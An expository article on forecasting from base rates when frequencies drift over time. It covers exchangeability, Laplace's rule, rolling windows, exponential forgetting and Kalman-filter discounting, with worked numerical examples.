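# Discounting Older Cases When Base Rates Drift Over Time

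## Base rates, reference classes and what it means for a frequency to drift

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. The reference class is the set of past cases they treat as comparable. This method works well while the true frequency is stable, but over a long record the frequency often drifts, meaning that it changes gradually or suddenly. Older cases then reflect conditions that no longer hold, so forecasters commonly discount them, giving a case less weight the older it is. Discounting leaves less evidence, however, and a frequency from a few recent cases can be far off by chance. How much weight an old case deserves therefore depends on how the frequency has changed, which forecasters usually have to infer from the same record.

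In November 2021, the forecasting course *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) asked whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. American presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, a base rate of about 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days. Excluding the five presidents who left office sooner than that narrows the reference class to 53 terms and raises the base rate to 92%.

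No rule picks out a single correct reference class. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Beck cites the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who observed that any event belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that a narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases. Beck faces the same problem when he asks whether to count the last 10 years, the last 50 or all of known history, except that here the class is narrowed by age. Discounting narrows the class more gradually than a cut-off date does.

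If 5% of a population has red hair, Beck points out, a random member has a 5% chance of having it, because there is a real population to count. But if North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of recent years (Beck's number is arbitrary), the chance of a test next year would not necessarily be 5%, because tests depend on political decisions. For events like these, the "true frequency" is the chance of the event in a given year. This chance is a quantity in a model, and nobody observes it directly, but a forecaster can still ask when it is reasonable to treat it as fixed.

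### When every case deserves equal weight

Giving all past cases equal weight is reasonable when their order carries no information. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. For example, if one event occurs in three years, a forecaster who treats the years as exchangeable considers it equally probable that the event came in the first, second or third year. The forecaster also considers all reorderings of any longer record equally probable. In symbols, P(x₁, …, xₙ) stays the same under every permutation of the x's. Costa explains in *From exchangeability to rational belief* that beliefs about the next case should then depend on how often the event has occurred, not on when it occurred.

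Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the idea of exchangeability through the English logician W. E. Johnson to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti proved in 1931 that anyone who regards an endless sequence of yes-or-no cases as exchangeable must reason as though every case had the same unknown probability θ, with some spread of belief about its value.

To get a number out of this, the forecaster needs a starting spread of belief, the prior. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 whose height at θ is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1−θ)ᵇ⁻¹. A record with s events in n cases has a probability proportional to θˢ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the product is another beta curve, with parameters a + s and b + n − s. Its average is the estimate for the next case:

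estimate = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

The parameters a and b behave like cases the forecaster saw before the record began, a of them with the event and b without. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, calls them virtual observations. The formula contains no dates, so a case from last year and a case from a century ago each add one to n.

Setting a = b = 1 makes every rate equally plausible at the start and yields the rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2), which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the rising of the sun. If a colleague is late to the first two meetings, the rule gives them a 1/4 chance of being on time for the third, while the raw frequency would give zero. In Costa's example, seven successes in ten cases give a beta curve with parameters 8 and 4, so the estimate is 67% instead of 70%.

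Laplace's rule often starts from a poor estimate. Before any data, it puts the chance of the event at one half, which, as the course text remarks, means even odds that the first American president would resign. Davidson applies the rule to the arrival of AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and calculates that it would have implied a 91% chance of success in the first ten years of trying. The prior therefore matters a great deal when there are few cases. With a hundred cases it has little effect, and the assumption that all cases deserve equal weight affects the answer more.

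Zabell cites a remark by the statistician R. A. Fisher that the rule follows mathematically from its assumptions, so one can fault it only where a real case fails to meet them. A case fails to meet them if its rate drifts, or even if it might. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about order. A sequence that has strictly alternated between heads and tails is more likely to continue that pattern than a jumbled sequence with the same totals, so the order carries information that the totals leave out. Schwarz argues that a reasonable person who knows nothing further will divide belief among several kinds of process, some stable and some not, and that such a mixture is not exchangeable. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who gives any real credence to a drifting rate no longer has a case for strictly equal weights, though how unequal the weights should be remains an open question.

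### A hundred-year record with two answers

For example, in an invented 100-year record, an event happened in 8 of the first 80 years and in 6 of the last 20. The standard error in the table is the typical difference, due to chance alone, between an observed frequency and a constant true rate.

| Years counted | Events | Frequency | Laplace's rule | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 80 | 8 | 10% | 11.0% | 3.4 points |
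| Last 20 | 6 | 30% | 31.8% | 10.2 points |
| All 100 | 14 | 14% | 14.7% | 3.5 points |

Whether 14% or 30% is the better forecast for next year depends on whether the rate has changed. Laplace's rule shifts either figure by less than two points, so the prior doesn't help in choosing between them. If the rate never changed, 14% is a much better estimate because its sampling error is about a third as large. If the rate jumped to a new level twenty years ago, 14% is an average of two different periods and doesn't fit either one.

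Exchangeability offers a rough check on whether the rate is constant. If order carried no information, every way of scattering 14 events over 100 years would be equally probable, and six or more would fall in the last 20 years about 3% of the time. That is evidence against a constant rate, but weaker than it looks, because someone who searches a record for an odd stretch and then tests it will get a "3%" result far more often than 3% of the time. Even being sure that the rate has changed is not enough to make a forecast, because the right weights depend on how it changed.

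### Four patterns of drift

Machine learning researchers call the problem of drift over time "concept drift". In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) argue from simulations that faster drift generally calls for faster forgetting of old cases. But speed isn't the only consideration, because two base rates can move equally far in twenty years and still call for quite different treatment.

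Some rates wander, rising or falling a little each year with no preferred direction and no fixed level to return to. The frequency of high inflation in the United States is an approximate example. Looking back from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Beck counts 15 years with inflation above 5% among the previous 73, all of them in the first 43. Inflation then surged, which Beck attributes to the pandemic. The surge could reasonably be classed as a sudden break, but over the whole period the frequency of high inflation has not moved steadily in one direction or followed a regular schedule. When a rate wanders, last year is the best single guide to next year, and each earlier year is a slightly worse one because more random steps separate it from the present. The weights on older cases should therefore fall smoothly with age, without any case suddenly becoming worthless. Rolling windows apply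 this decline crudely, while exponential forgetting applies it gradually.

A steady trend is different because the next move is partly predictable. *Climate Change Indicators*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), shows heat waves in major American cities rising from an average of two a year in the 1960s to six a year in the 2010s and 2020s. Any average of past years reflects an earlier rate, so it comes out too low even if it strongly favours recent years. The old cases are still useful because they show how fast the rate has risen. Forecasting next year by extending a straight line fitted to the whole record in effect gives roughly the oldest third of the cases negative weight, because fewer heat waves in those years make the line steeper and the forecast higher. How steady a trend looks can also depend on where the record begins. A separate EPA index that starts in 1895 has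 its highest peak in the 1930s, during the Dust Bowl.

A break is a sudden, lasting change in the true frequency at one date. Federal deposit insurance took effect in the United States on 1 January 1934, and the insurer, the FDIC, counts nine bank failures that year against more than 9,000 in the four years before. Failures had averaged more than 600 a year from 1921 to 1929, which the FDIC says was ten times the rate of the previous decade. An equal-weight average over 1921–1933 is more than 1,100 failures a year, far too high to be a useful forecast for 1934 or 1935. Smooth discounting would do better, but thousands of irrelevant failures would still affect the forecast for years. After a clean break, every case since the break should get full weight and earlier cases none, even if that leaves very few to count.

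Few breaks in a base rate are clean. Before 2009 Oklahoma had perhaps one or two small earthquakes a year, and from 2014 it had one or two a day. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, links the increase to the underground disposal of wastewater from oil and gas production. Someone looking at a century of data would call this a break, but to someone making forecasts in 2011 it would have looked like a trend.

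When a frequency follows a recurring cycle, a case's phase in that cycle can matter more than its age. Tornadoes in the United States are most frequent in April, May and June, according to *Tornadoes, Climate Variability, and Climate Change* (2023), a fact sheet from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. For a forecast of next May, last May is therefore more useful than last December, although December is more recent. Longer, less regular cycles also affect tornado frequency. El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to bring fewer American tornadoes in winter and spring and a later peak, while La Niña, the cool phase, tends to bring more and an earlier peak. An old case from the matching phase should get more weight than a new one from the opposite phase.

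Each pattern implies a different forecast from the hundred-year record. A wandering rate implies a forecast somewhere between 14% and 30%, and a break at year 80 implies 30%. An upward trend implies a forecast above 30%, because the average over the last 20 years reflects the rate about ten years ago. If the last 20 years were the high phase of a slow cycle that is now turning, even 14% could be too high.

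### Apparent drift

All of this assumes that the events themselves became more or less common. Counts also change when people record events better or define them differently, as is well documented for tornadoes. The American record goes back to 1954, and the annual number of reported tornadoes has risen a good deal since then. Over the same decades, the population grew, the public became more aware of tornadoes, reporting practices and official guidelines changed, and Doppler radar was introduced. All of these affect how many weak tornadoes enter the database. When NOAA leaves out the weakest class, those rated 0 on the Fujita damage scale or its successor, the upward trend in annual numbers nearly disappears.

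The comparison does not rule out a real change, and NOAA allows that climate change or natural variability may explain part of the trend. The timing of the stronger tornadoes has also shifted. Days with at least one have become far less common since the 1970s, while days with thirty or more have become more common since the 1990s. But the increase in days with thirty or more coincides with the introduction of a new radar network between 1992 and 1997, and NOAA finds no statistically significant trend over the thirty years to 2022. EPA guards its heat-wave figures against part of this problem by applying the same definition to every year and using cities with data from a consistent location.

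How a forecaster should handle apparent drift depends on the question. If the question is how many tornadoes the database will list next year, a change in recording matters as much as a real change in frequency, so counts from before the radar network deserve less weight. To forecast how many tornadoes will strike, it is better to correct the old counts, or to use only a class of events that observers have always recorded reliably, so that the older evidence remains usable.

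Suppose that observers in the first 80 years of the hundred-year record noticed only one event in three. Those 80 years then amount to about 27 years of full observation, and 14 events in 47 such years make a rate of 30%, the same as in the last 20 years alone. Including the older cases reduces the standard error from about 10 percentage points to about 7. The correction requires independent evidence of what share of events the early observers missed. The low early count is not enough, because a lower true rate could have produced the same eight recorded events.

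## Rolling windows and exponential forgetting

A forecaster who suspects drift in a record like the hundred-year example, but doesn't know its pattern, needs a rule for giving older years less weight. The two most common rules are the rolling window and exponential forgetting. Both take a weighted average of past cases, with weights that sum to 1, and differ only in how a case's weight depends on its age. In the formulas below, the most recent year has age 0.

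A rolling window of n periods gives a weight of 1/n to each of the latest n cases and no weight to anything older. Exponential forgetting multiplies a case's weight by the discount factor λ every time the case ages by one period. In a record of t periods, a case of age j has the weight

wⱼ = (1 − λ)λʲ / (1 − λᵗ)

The denominator makes the weights sum to 1. In a long record, it is so close to 1 that forecasters often omit it. With λ = 0.95, a ten-year-old case counts 60% as much as the newest one, and a fifty-year-old case counts 8% as much. Setting λ = 1 restores equal weights.

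### Discounted counts

Nobody has to recalculate all the weights each year. It is enough to keep two running totals, S for events and N for cases, and to shrink both before adding the newest data:

S ← λS + new events

N ← λN + new cases

The estimate is S/N. Suppose that events in the hundred-year record are spread evenly within each period, at 0.1 per year for the first 80 years and 0.3 per year for the last 20. With λ = 0.95, S ends at 4.55 and N at 19.9, so the estimate is about 23%. This is the weighted average of the 30% rate in the last 20 years, which have 65% of the weight, and the 10% rate in the first 80, which have 35%. The unweighted full record gives 14%, and a 20-year window gives 30%.

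Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to Robert G. Brown, an analyst for the US Navy in the Second World War. A mechanical computing device used Brown's 1944 model for tracking submarines to calculate how far ahead of the target a destroyer should aim its depth charges. In the early 1950s he adapted the model to data that arrive period by period, such as the demand for spare parts. A 20-month moving average needs 20 stored figures for every part, while exponential forgetting needs only the running totals. Gardner credits this reduction in storage for the method's spread through the Navy's inventory systems. Brown presented the work at a conference in 1956 and published a book on it in 1959. Charles Holt independently described a similar method for data with trends in a 1957 memorandum.

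Discounted counts also fit into the beta update for yes-or-no cases. The prior's virtual observations, a and b, join the discounted totals:

estimate = (a + S) / (a + b + N)

Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, use this version, in which the prior never fades. Laplace's prior, a = b = 1, barely changes the full-record estimate, but it moves the discounted estimate from 22.9% to 25.4%. With λ = 0.95 and one case a year, N can't grow beyond 20, so the prior always keeps at least 2/22 of the total weight. One can instead add a and b to the running totals at the start and discount them along with everything else. After a hundred years they would retain 0.6% of their original weight.

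Some events can happen several times in one period, as heat waves do. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent events in a period when the average number is μ. Belief about μ then takes the form of a gamma curve, which covers all positive numbers and has two parameters, A and B, and an average of A/B. A plays the part of events already seen and B the part of periods already observed. After a period with y events, the discounted update is

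A ← λA + y

B ← λB + 1

For example, a forecaster with A = 40 and B = 20 expects two events a year. If five occur and λ = 0.95, A becomes 43, B stays at 20 and the estimate rises to 2.15. Hansen and Tong (2026), in *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating*, note that once B stops changing, the procedure moves the estimate by a fixed share, 1 − λ, of the latest forecast error. Here the error is 3 and the share is 5%, which gives the same increase of 0.15. They credit this filter to Harvey and Fernandes (1989), who showed that its forecasts are exponentially weighted averages of past counts.

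### How much evidence is left

With one case per period, N settles at 1/(1 − λ), because at that level the yearly loss of weight equals the one case that arrives. Hansen and Tong call this number the effective memory, and it is 20 for λ = 0.95. The effective sample size, 1/Σw², is larger. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, calculate Σw² for both schemes. For a window it is 1/n, so the effective sample size is simply n. For exponential weights their formula simplifies to

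effective sample size = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) × (1 − λᵗ)/(1 + λᵗ)

The second factor approaches 1 as the record gets longer, leaving (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), or 39 for λ = 0.95. This limit exceeds the total weight of 20 because a case at half weight contributes half as much to the average but only a quarter as much to its sampling variance.

| λ | Half-life (years) | Total weight | Effective sample size | Estimate from the hundred-year record |
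|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 5 | 9 | 29.8% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10 | 19 | 27.6% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 39 | 22.9% |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 50 | 99 | 17.7% |

The total weights and effective sample sizes in the table are for very long records. A hundred years is long enough for λ = 0.95, where the exact effective sample size is 38.5, but not for λ = 0.98, where it is 76 instead of 99.

These conversions allow a fair comparison of the two schemes. A 39-year window has the same effective sample size as λ = 0.95 and the same average age of evidence, 19 years. But the window gives an estimate of 20% and exponential forgetting gives 23%, because exponential forgetting puts more weight on the newest cases, balanced by small weights on very old ones.

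The difference between 20 and 39 also affects how uncertain a forecaster should be. With an effective sample size of 39, sampling error alone gives the 23% estimate a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A beta curve built from the discounted counts is as wide as if there were only 20 cases, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The extra width allows for changes in the rate since the older cases occurred. In the simplest model of a wandering rate, this allowance is almost exactly right if λ suits the speed of drift.

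Brock and Nagler's work also shows that 1/Σw², which assumes independent cases, can overstate the effective sample size when cases are dependent. In one of their examples, all the observations in a block share the same random disturbance, so a block contains no more information than a single observation. Bank failures in the same panic come close to this, and a forecaster who counts each one as a separate case will overstate the effective sample size under either scheme.

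### Sudden jumps and lasting uncertainty

Every event moves a rolling-window estimate twice, once when it enters the window and once when it leaves. Suppose next year passes without an event. The estimate falls from 30% to 25% if the year dropping out of the 20-year window had an event, and stays at 30% if it didn't. The new evidence is the same either way, so the 5-point difference depends entirely on what happened twenty years ago. Under exponential forgetting with λ = 0.95, a year without an event lowers the estimate from 22.9% to 21.8% and a year with one raises it to 26.8%, whatever happened in the oldest years. But old cases never drop out completely, and in a long record those more than 40 years old still hold 13% of the weight.

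With equal weights, N grows as cases arrive, so the uncertainty shrinks towards zero and each new case changes the estimate less. Hill and Rodrigues (2022), in *Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting*, explain that when the quantity is changing, the estimate settles on one value and stops following the truth. Forgetting prevents this by limiting how much evidence is retained. With λ = 0.95, the standard error of a 23% estimate never falls much below 7 points, even with ten thousand years of data. A rolling window has a similar minimum, set by its length. If the rate is constant, both methods lose precision without any benefit.

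A fixed λ can also discard old evidence faster than new evidence arrives. Hill and Rodrigues describe this problem, called blow-up, in regression models whose coefficients change over time. When little new information arrives for several periods, the model keeps discounting old data at the same rate, and its estimates start to follow noise. The same happens to a base rate when cases are scarce. A forecaster who discounts by 5% a year but sees only one case a decade has an effective sample size of about 4, and each new case gets 40% of the weight. Whether λ = 0.95 is mild or severe therefore depends on how many cases each period contains.

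One remedy that Hill and Rodrigues examine pulls the uncertainty towards a reference level chosen in advance, so that it can't grow without limit. In simulations and in forecasts of American inflation and share returns, limiting the uncertainty worked better than adjusting the speed of forgetting to the size of recent errors.

### When no new cases arrive

A year in which the event could have happened but didn't counts as a case and lowers the estimate. In a long run of such years, S shrinks by 5% a year while N stays near 20, so the estimate halves about every 14 years and approaches zero. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) describes the equivalent for Poisson counts, where the gamma curve's event parameter A shrinks towards zero as long as a point in the network receives no traffic.

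In a year with no cases at all, however, such as a year without rocket launches when estimating how often launches fail, S and N shrink by the same proportion, so S/N doesn't change. Raj and Kalyani use this in a problem where a program must choose repeatedly among several options whose success rates drift, and learns nothing about the options it passes over. Their method discounts those options' counts anyway, which leaves each estimate almost unchanged but widens the uncertainty around it, so the program eventually tries the neglected options again. SMPyBandits' *Policies.Posterior.DiscountedBeta module*, software for the same kind of problem, has a separate step for discounting when there is no new observation. Its default λ is 0.95, which its documentation describes as empirically reasonable for short experiments.

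The estimate does not stay exactly where it was, because the prior is not discounted. As the data fade, the prior gains weight and the forecast drifts towards the prior mean, a/(a + b), which is 50% with Laplace's prior. In the hundred-year example, fifty years without cases would raise the estimate from 25% to 38%, even though the event has never been that common in either part of the record.

Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, proposed a more sensible place to return to, the long-run average. Their method combines a discounted log-likelihood, which measures how well a candidate rate fits the recent data, with its long-run expected value. For yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson counts, the result in a stable setting is

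estimate = α × discounted frequency + (1 − α) × long-run average

The data get a weight of α, a number between 0 and 1, and the anchor gets the rest. With λ = 0.95, α = 0.7 and the record's overall rate of 14% as the anchor, the estimate is about 20%. Hansen and Tong show that the anchor works like imaginary data centred on the long-run average. Here, the total weight of 20 is made up of 14 cases' worth of real evidence and 6 imaginary cases at 14%. A forecaster could get the same estimate from Raj and Kalyani's update by using a prior centred on 14%, with 3 virtual observations for every 7 discounted real ones.

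Anchoring also makes the forecast depend on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. Plain discounting gives the same 23% for next year and for fifty years from now. Donker van Heel and Shephard's method multiplies the data's contribution by λ for each further period, so the example's forecast is 20% for next year, 19% for ten years ahead and 15% for fifty. The forecast falls in the same way as time passes without new data.

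Anchoring assumes that the rate has a stable average to return to. If the rate in the example has jumped for good, an anchor at 14% will keep the forecast too low indefinitely. In Donker van Heel and Shephard's application, the anchor has little effect. They fitted the method to 573 months of answers to an American survey about household finances, and the best fit had α = 0.95 and λ = 0.65, a half-life of about 1.6 months. They conclude that shifts in households' expectations tend to last a long time. In their simulations, when the anchor has nearly all the weight, λ hardly affects the forecast and is hard to estimate even from 10,000 observations. A follow-up, *Filtering without recursion and some of its uses in financial economics* (2026), extends anchoring to any set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, which includes rolling windows.

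### The trade-off between noise and outdated cases

Brock and Nagler split the error of a weighted forecast into two parts. The learning part comes from chance variation in a limited sample, and it grows as the effective sample size shrinks. The drift part comes from giving weight to cases whose true frequency differs from the one being forecast. For prediction problems in general, they prove that the two parts together limit the error. For a simple weighted average, the split is exact. If the cases are independent and each has the same variance σ² around its true rate, then

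expected squared error = σ² / (effective sample size) + (weighted average of past true rates − next true rate)²

Collecting more data with the same weights on old and new periods reduces only the learning part of the error. The drift part depends on the weights and on the path of the true rate. After a single break, the drift part is the share of weight on cases from before the break times the change in the rate, all squared. With λ = 0.95 and a jump from 10% to 30% twenty years ago, 35% of the weight is on outdated years, and the estimate is on average 7 percentage points too low.

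The next table applies the formula to the hundred-year record, first assuming that the rate was always 14%, then assuming that it jumped from 10% to 30% at year 80. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points, calculated using each year's own variance instead of a common σ².

| Method | Estimate | Effective sample size | Typical error if the rate was constant | Typical error if the rate jumped |
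|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 14% | 100 | 3.5 | 16.4 |
| λ = 0.95, anchored at 14% with α = 0.7 | 20% | 56 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| λ = 0.95 | 23% | 39 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 20-year window | 30% | 20 | 7.8 | 10.2 |

If the rate was constant, every form of discounting makes the forecast worse. If it jumped, exponential forgetting does about as well as the 20-year window, even though the window starts exactly at the break and has no drift error. The window's small sample adds about as much error as the outdated cases add to exponential forgetting. A forecaster who didn't know the date of the break would probably choose a worse window. The typical error would be 14.5 points with a 10-year window and 11.7 points with a 40-year window.

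Brock and Nagler's simulations show that the best weights depend on how the average drifts. In a series of 2,048 observations whose average jumped 256 observations before the end, the best window was close to 256 observations long. In a series whose average rose steadily, an intermediate speed of exponential decay did best among those they tried. They could calculate the drift error directly in both simulations because they knew the true path of the average. A forecaster who has only past observations has to assume something about how the rate moves before choosing λ.

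## Models in which the rate wanders gradually

The simplest assumption about a drifting rate is that it takes a small random step each year. The forecaster never sees the rate itself, only an observation equal to the rate plus noise:

yₜ = θₜ + εₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

Here θₜ is the true rate in year t and yₜ is the observation, which is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no event. The noise εₜ has variance V, and the step ηₜ has variance W. Both average zero, and neither depends on what happened in earlier years. Statisticians call this the local level model, or the random walk plus noise model.

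Suppose the rate is about 20% and typically moves by 2 percentage points a year, meaning that the yearly step has a standard deviation of 0.02. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so over 25 years the rate typically moves 10 points (0.02 × √25), not 50. A single yes-or-no observation has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The drift-to-noise ratio δ is the step's standard deviation divided by the observation's, here 0.02/0.4 = 0.05.

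### One update of the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is a procedure for tracking a moving quantity through noisy observations. The forecaster starts each year with an estimate m and a variance C, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The rate may have moved since last year, so the variance grows while the estimate stays put:

R = C + W

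When the new observation y arrives, the forecaster calculates the forecast error, y − m, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the observation. The share of the error to correct, K, is known as the gain:

K = R / (R + V)

m ← m + K(y − m)

C ← (1 − K)R

The gain is large when the forecaster is unsure of the rate, and small when the observation is noisy. In the example, suppose the estimate is 22.7% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so C = 0.0078. Adding W = 0.0004 gives R = 0.0082, and dividing by R + V = 0.1682 gives a gain of 0.049. If the event happens, the error is 77.3 points and the estimate rises by 3.8 points to 26.5%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls by 1.1 points to 21.6%. Either way, C returns to 0.0078, because the observation removes as much uncertainty as the year's drift added.

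For a forecaster with no prior information, the first gain is 1, since the first observation is the only evidence. With δ = 0.05, the gain falls to 0.064 by year 20 and 0.051 by year 40, then settles at 0.049. From then on, each new estimate is 95.1% of the old estimate plus 4.9% of the new observation, which is exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − K.

### From the speed of drift to the discount factor

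At the balance point, the variance after an update equals the variance before the year's drift. Substituting K = 1 − λ into the update equations then gives (1 − λ)² = δ²λ, or

δ = (1 − λ)/√λ

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, reach the same formula by another route. The change from one observation to the next contains this year's noise minus last year's. A high observation therefore tends to produce a rise followed by a fall, and successive changes have a correlation of −1/(2 + δ²). Exponential forgetting with discount factor λ is the best forecast for a series whose successive changes have a correlation of −λ/(1 + λ²). Setting the two equal gives a quadratic equation in λ, and its root between 0 and 1 is

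λ = 1 + δ²/2 − δ√(1 + δ²/4)

Their argument uses only averages and variances, so the noise and the steps don't have to follow a normal curve. The best weights are equal when δ is 0, and all the weight moves to the latest observation as δ grows without limit.

For δ = 0.05 the formula gives λ = 0.951 and a half-life of 13.9 years. The next table shows what happens if the forecaster assumes half or twice as much drift, with the noise still at 0.4. Its last two columns apply each λ to the hundred-year record, which had events in 10% of the first 80 years and 30% of the last 20.

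| Typical yearly step | δ | λ | Half-life (years) | Estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.025 | 0.975 | 27.7 | 18.6% | 6.3 points |
| 2 points | 0.05 | 0.951 | 13.9 | 22.7% | 8.8 points |
| 4 points | 0.10 | 0.905 | 6.9 | 27.3% | 12.3 points |

For small δ, the half-life is very nearly 0.69/δ, so doubling the assumed drift roughly halves it.

The estimates differ by almost nine points across the table, but misjudging the drift adds much less than that to the typical error. If the typical step is 2 points, the best λ gives a typical error of 8.8 points in estimating the current rate, and either of the other two values gives 9.9 points. At the best λ, sampling noise and outdated cases contribute almost equally to the error. With too much discounting, most of the error is sampling noise, and with too little, most of it comes from outdated cases.

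The model also explains why the extra width of a beta curve built from discounted counts is about right. At the balance point, C = (1 − λ)V. This is the variance of an average of 1/(1 − λ) cases, and 1/(1 − λ) is the total weight of the discounted cases. About half of C comes from sampling error, and the rest comes from drift since the older cases occurred.

Pesaran and colleagues warn that exponential weights can be a poor approximation when the record is short and λ is close to 1. The best weights then flatten towards the start of the record instead of falling by the same proportion each year. With λ = 0.975 and a hundred years of data, the first year should get nearly twice its exponential weight. Using the best weights lowers the estimate only from 18.6% to 18.0%, and with λ = 0.951 the difference is about a tenth of a percentage point.

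In practice the forecaster has to estimate V and W from data. In *Dynamic Linear Models with R*, Petris, Petrone and Campagnoli (2007) fit the model to yearly precipitation at Lake Superior from 1900 to 1986. The values that make the data most probable are V = 9.47 and W = 0.121, in square inches. A typical year's precipitation therefore differs from the underlying level by about 3.1 inches, while the level moves by about 0.35 inches a year. That makes δ about 0.11 and the half-life about six years. But the standard error of W is 0.103, nearly as large as the estimate itself. Moving W up or down by one standard error changes the half-life to 4.5 or 16 years, so the speed of drift is quite uncertain even with 87 years of measurements.

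### Forecasts further ahead

Petris and colleagues point out that weighting rules alone don't rest on a probability model, so they provide no standard way to measure a forecast's uncertainty. Like plain discounting, the random-walk model gives the same central forecast at every horizon, because the steps have no preferred direction. But each further year adds a step with variance W, so the variance of the rate k years ahead is C + kW, where C is the variance of the current rate. The variance of the observation itself is C + kW + V, where V is the variance of the observation noise.

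| Years ahead | Central forecast | Standard deviation of the rate | 90% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 9.1 points | 8% to 38% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 10.9 points | 5% to 41% |
| 25 | 22.7% | 13.3 points | 1% to 45% |
| 50 | 22.7% | 16.7 points | −5% to 50% |

The interval widens slowly at first because most of the uncertainty is about today's rate. Future drift becomes the larger source of uncertainty only after about twenty years. The negative figure in the last row is an error caused by the normal approximation.

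The width of the interval matters for questions that span several years, but not for a single yes-or-no event next year, which has a probability of 22.7% regardless. Treating 22.7% as exact gives about an 8% chance of ten years without an event. Using a beta distribution with the same mean and a total weight of 20 raises this to about 12%, even with no further drift, because the rate may be low enough to make such a long gap unsurprising.

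### Discount factors in place of a drift variance

Few forecasters have a clear opinion about the variance of a rate's yearly step. *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*, the standard textbook by West and Harrison, avoids the question by specifying how quickly information goes out of date. Instead of adding W to the variance each year, the forecaster divides the variance by a discount factor:

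R = C/λ

This is the same as setting W = C(1 − λ)/λ. With λ = 0.951, the variance grows by about 5% each year before the new observation arrives. Once the filter has converged, the gain is again 1 − λ, and the implied W equals the one in the formula for δ.

The short cut is more useful in models with several parts, such as a level, a slope and a seasonal pattern. W is then a table of variances and covariances. *Discounting*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, calls W the most difficult quantity to elicit and shows that many different tables can describe the same observable behaviour. A discount factor replaces the table with one number, or one for each part of the model.

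Petris and colleagues report that the discount factor is usually set between 0.9 and 0.99. SAS's *Discount Factors in Dynamic Linear Models*, the manual page for a commercial statistics package, gives the same range in its July 2026 version. This range corresponds to values of δ in the random-walk model from about 0.105 down to 0.01, and to half-lives from 6.6 to 69 periods. A factor of 0.99 means a half-life of 69 years with yearly data but less than six years with monthly data, so a forecaster who uses a conventional value without checking the length of the period may discount far too quickly or too slowly.

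The two versions also behave differently when no data arrive. With a fixed W, the variance grows by the same amount each year, whereas repeated discounting increases it by the same percentage, which causes the blow-up that Hill and Rodrigues describe. Forecasting many years ahead raises the same difficulty because there are no data yet for those years. Fifty years of compounding at λ = 0.951 would give the rate a standard deviation of 31 points, compared with 17 under a fixed W. *Discounting* therefore recommends calculating W for the next period and using that value for all later ones.

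### Counts and proportions

The Kalman filter's formulas for uncertainty assume noise of constant size, which fits zeros and ones or small counts poorly. In 1979 the statistician Jim Q. Smith generalised the model to other kinds of data, including proportions and Poisson counts. His method represents belief about the rate as a curve and raises the curve's height to the power λ between observations. Fernandes (1990) explains in *Non-Gaussian Structural Time Series Models* that this leaves the peak where it was. It also flattens the curve, so the forecaster becomes less certain.

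For a beta curve with parameters a and b, power discounting gives

a ← 1 + λ(a − 1)

b ← 1 + λ(b − 1)

A forecaster who starts with Laplace's prior, a = b = 1, and adds each year's result gets a = 1 + S and b = 1 + N − S. This is the version of discounted counts in which the prior never fades. The curve peaks at the plain estimate S/N, but the probability to use for a forecast is the mean, which moves towards 50% as the forecaster looks further ahead. Fernandes quotes Key and Godolphin's objection that a steady model should give the same forecast at every horizon.

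Harvey and Fernandes instead multiply both parameters by λ, which leaves the mean a/(a + b) unchanged and increases the variance. The equivalent rule for Poisson counts divides the gamma curve's variance by exactly λ, just as a discount factor does in the Kalman filter. Starting from a = b = 0 gives the plain estimate S/N. The discounted counts are therefore both a convenient way to calculate a weighted average and a close counterpart of the random-walk model for data that can't be negative.

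One of their applications is the number of goals England scored against Scotland in football matches at Hampden Park in Glasgow, usually played every second year. Fernandes finds that the best-fitting λ for the Poisson version is 0.844 per match, a half-life of about four matches, or eight years. The forecast for the next match is 0.82 goals. If the rate were known to be 0.82, the chance of no goals would be 44% and the chance of more than three would be 1.0%. The model allows for uncertainty in the rate, which raises these chances to 47% and 1.8%.

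Fernandes also tries a model in which the number of goals varies more from match to match than the Poisson distribution allows. The best λ is then 0.965, with a half-life of about 19 matches, and the forecast rises to 1.19 goals. The two models fit almost equally well, and the Poisson version scores slightly better on the standard criteria because it has one fewer parameter. A forecaster can hardly tell from these matches alone whether England's scoring rate changed quickly or the results were just very noisy, yet one forecast is 45% higher than the other. A forecaster who underestimates the noise tends to mistake it for drift and discount old cases too fast.

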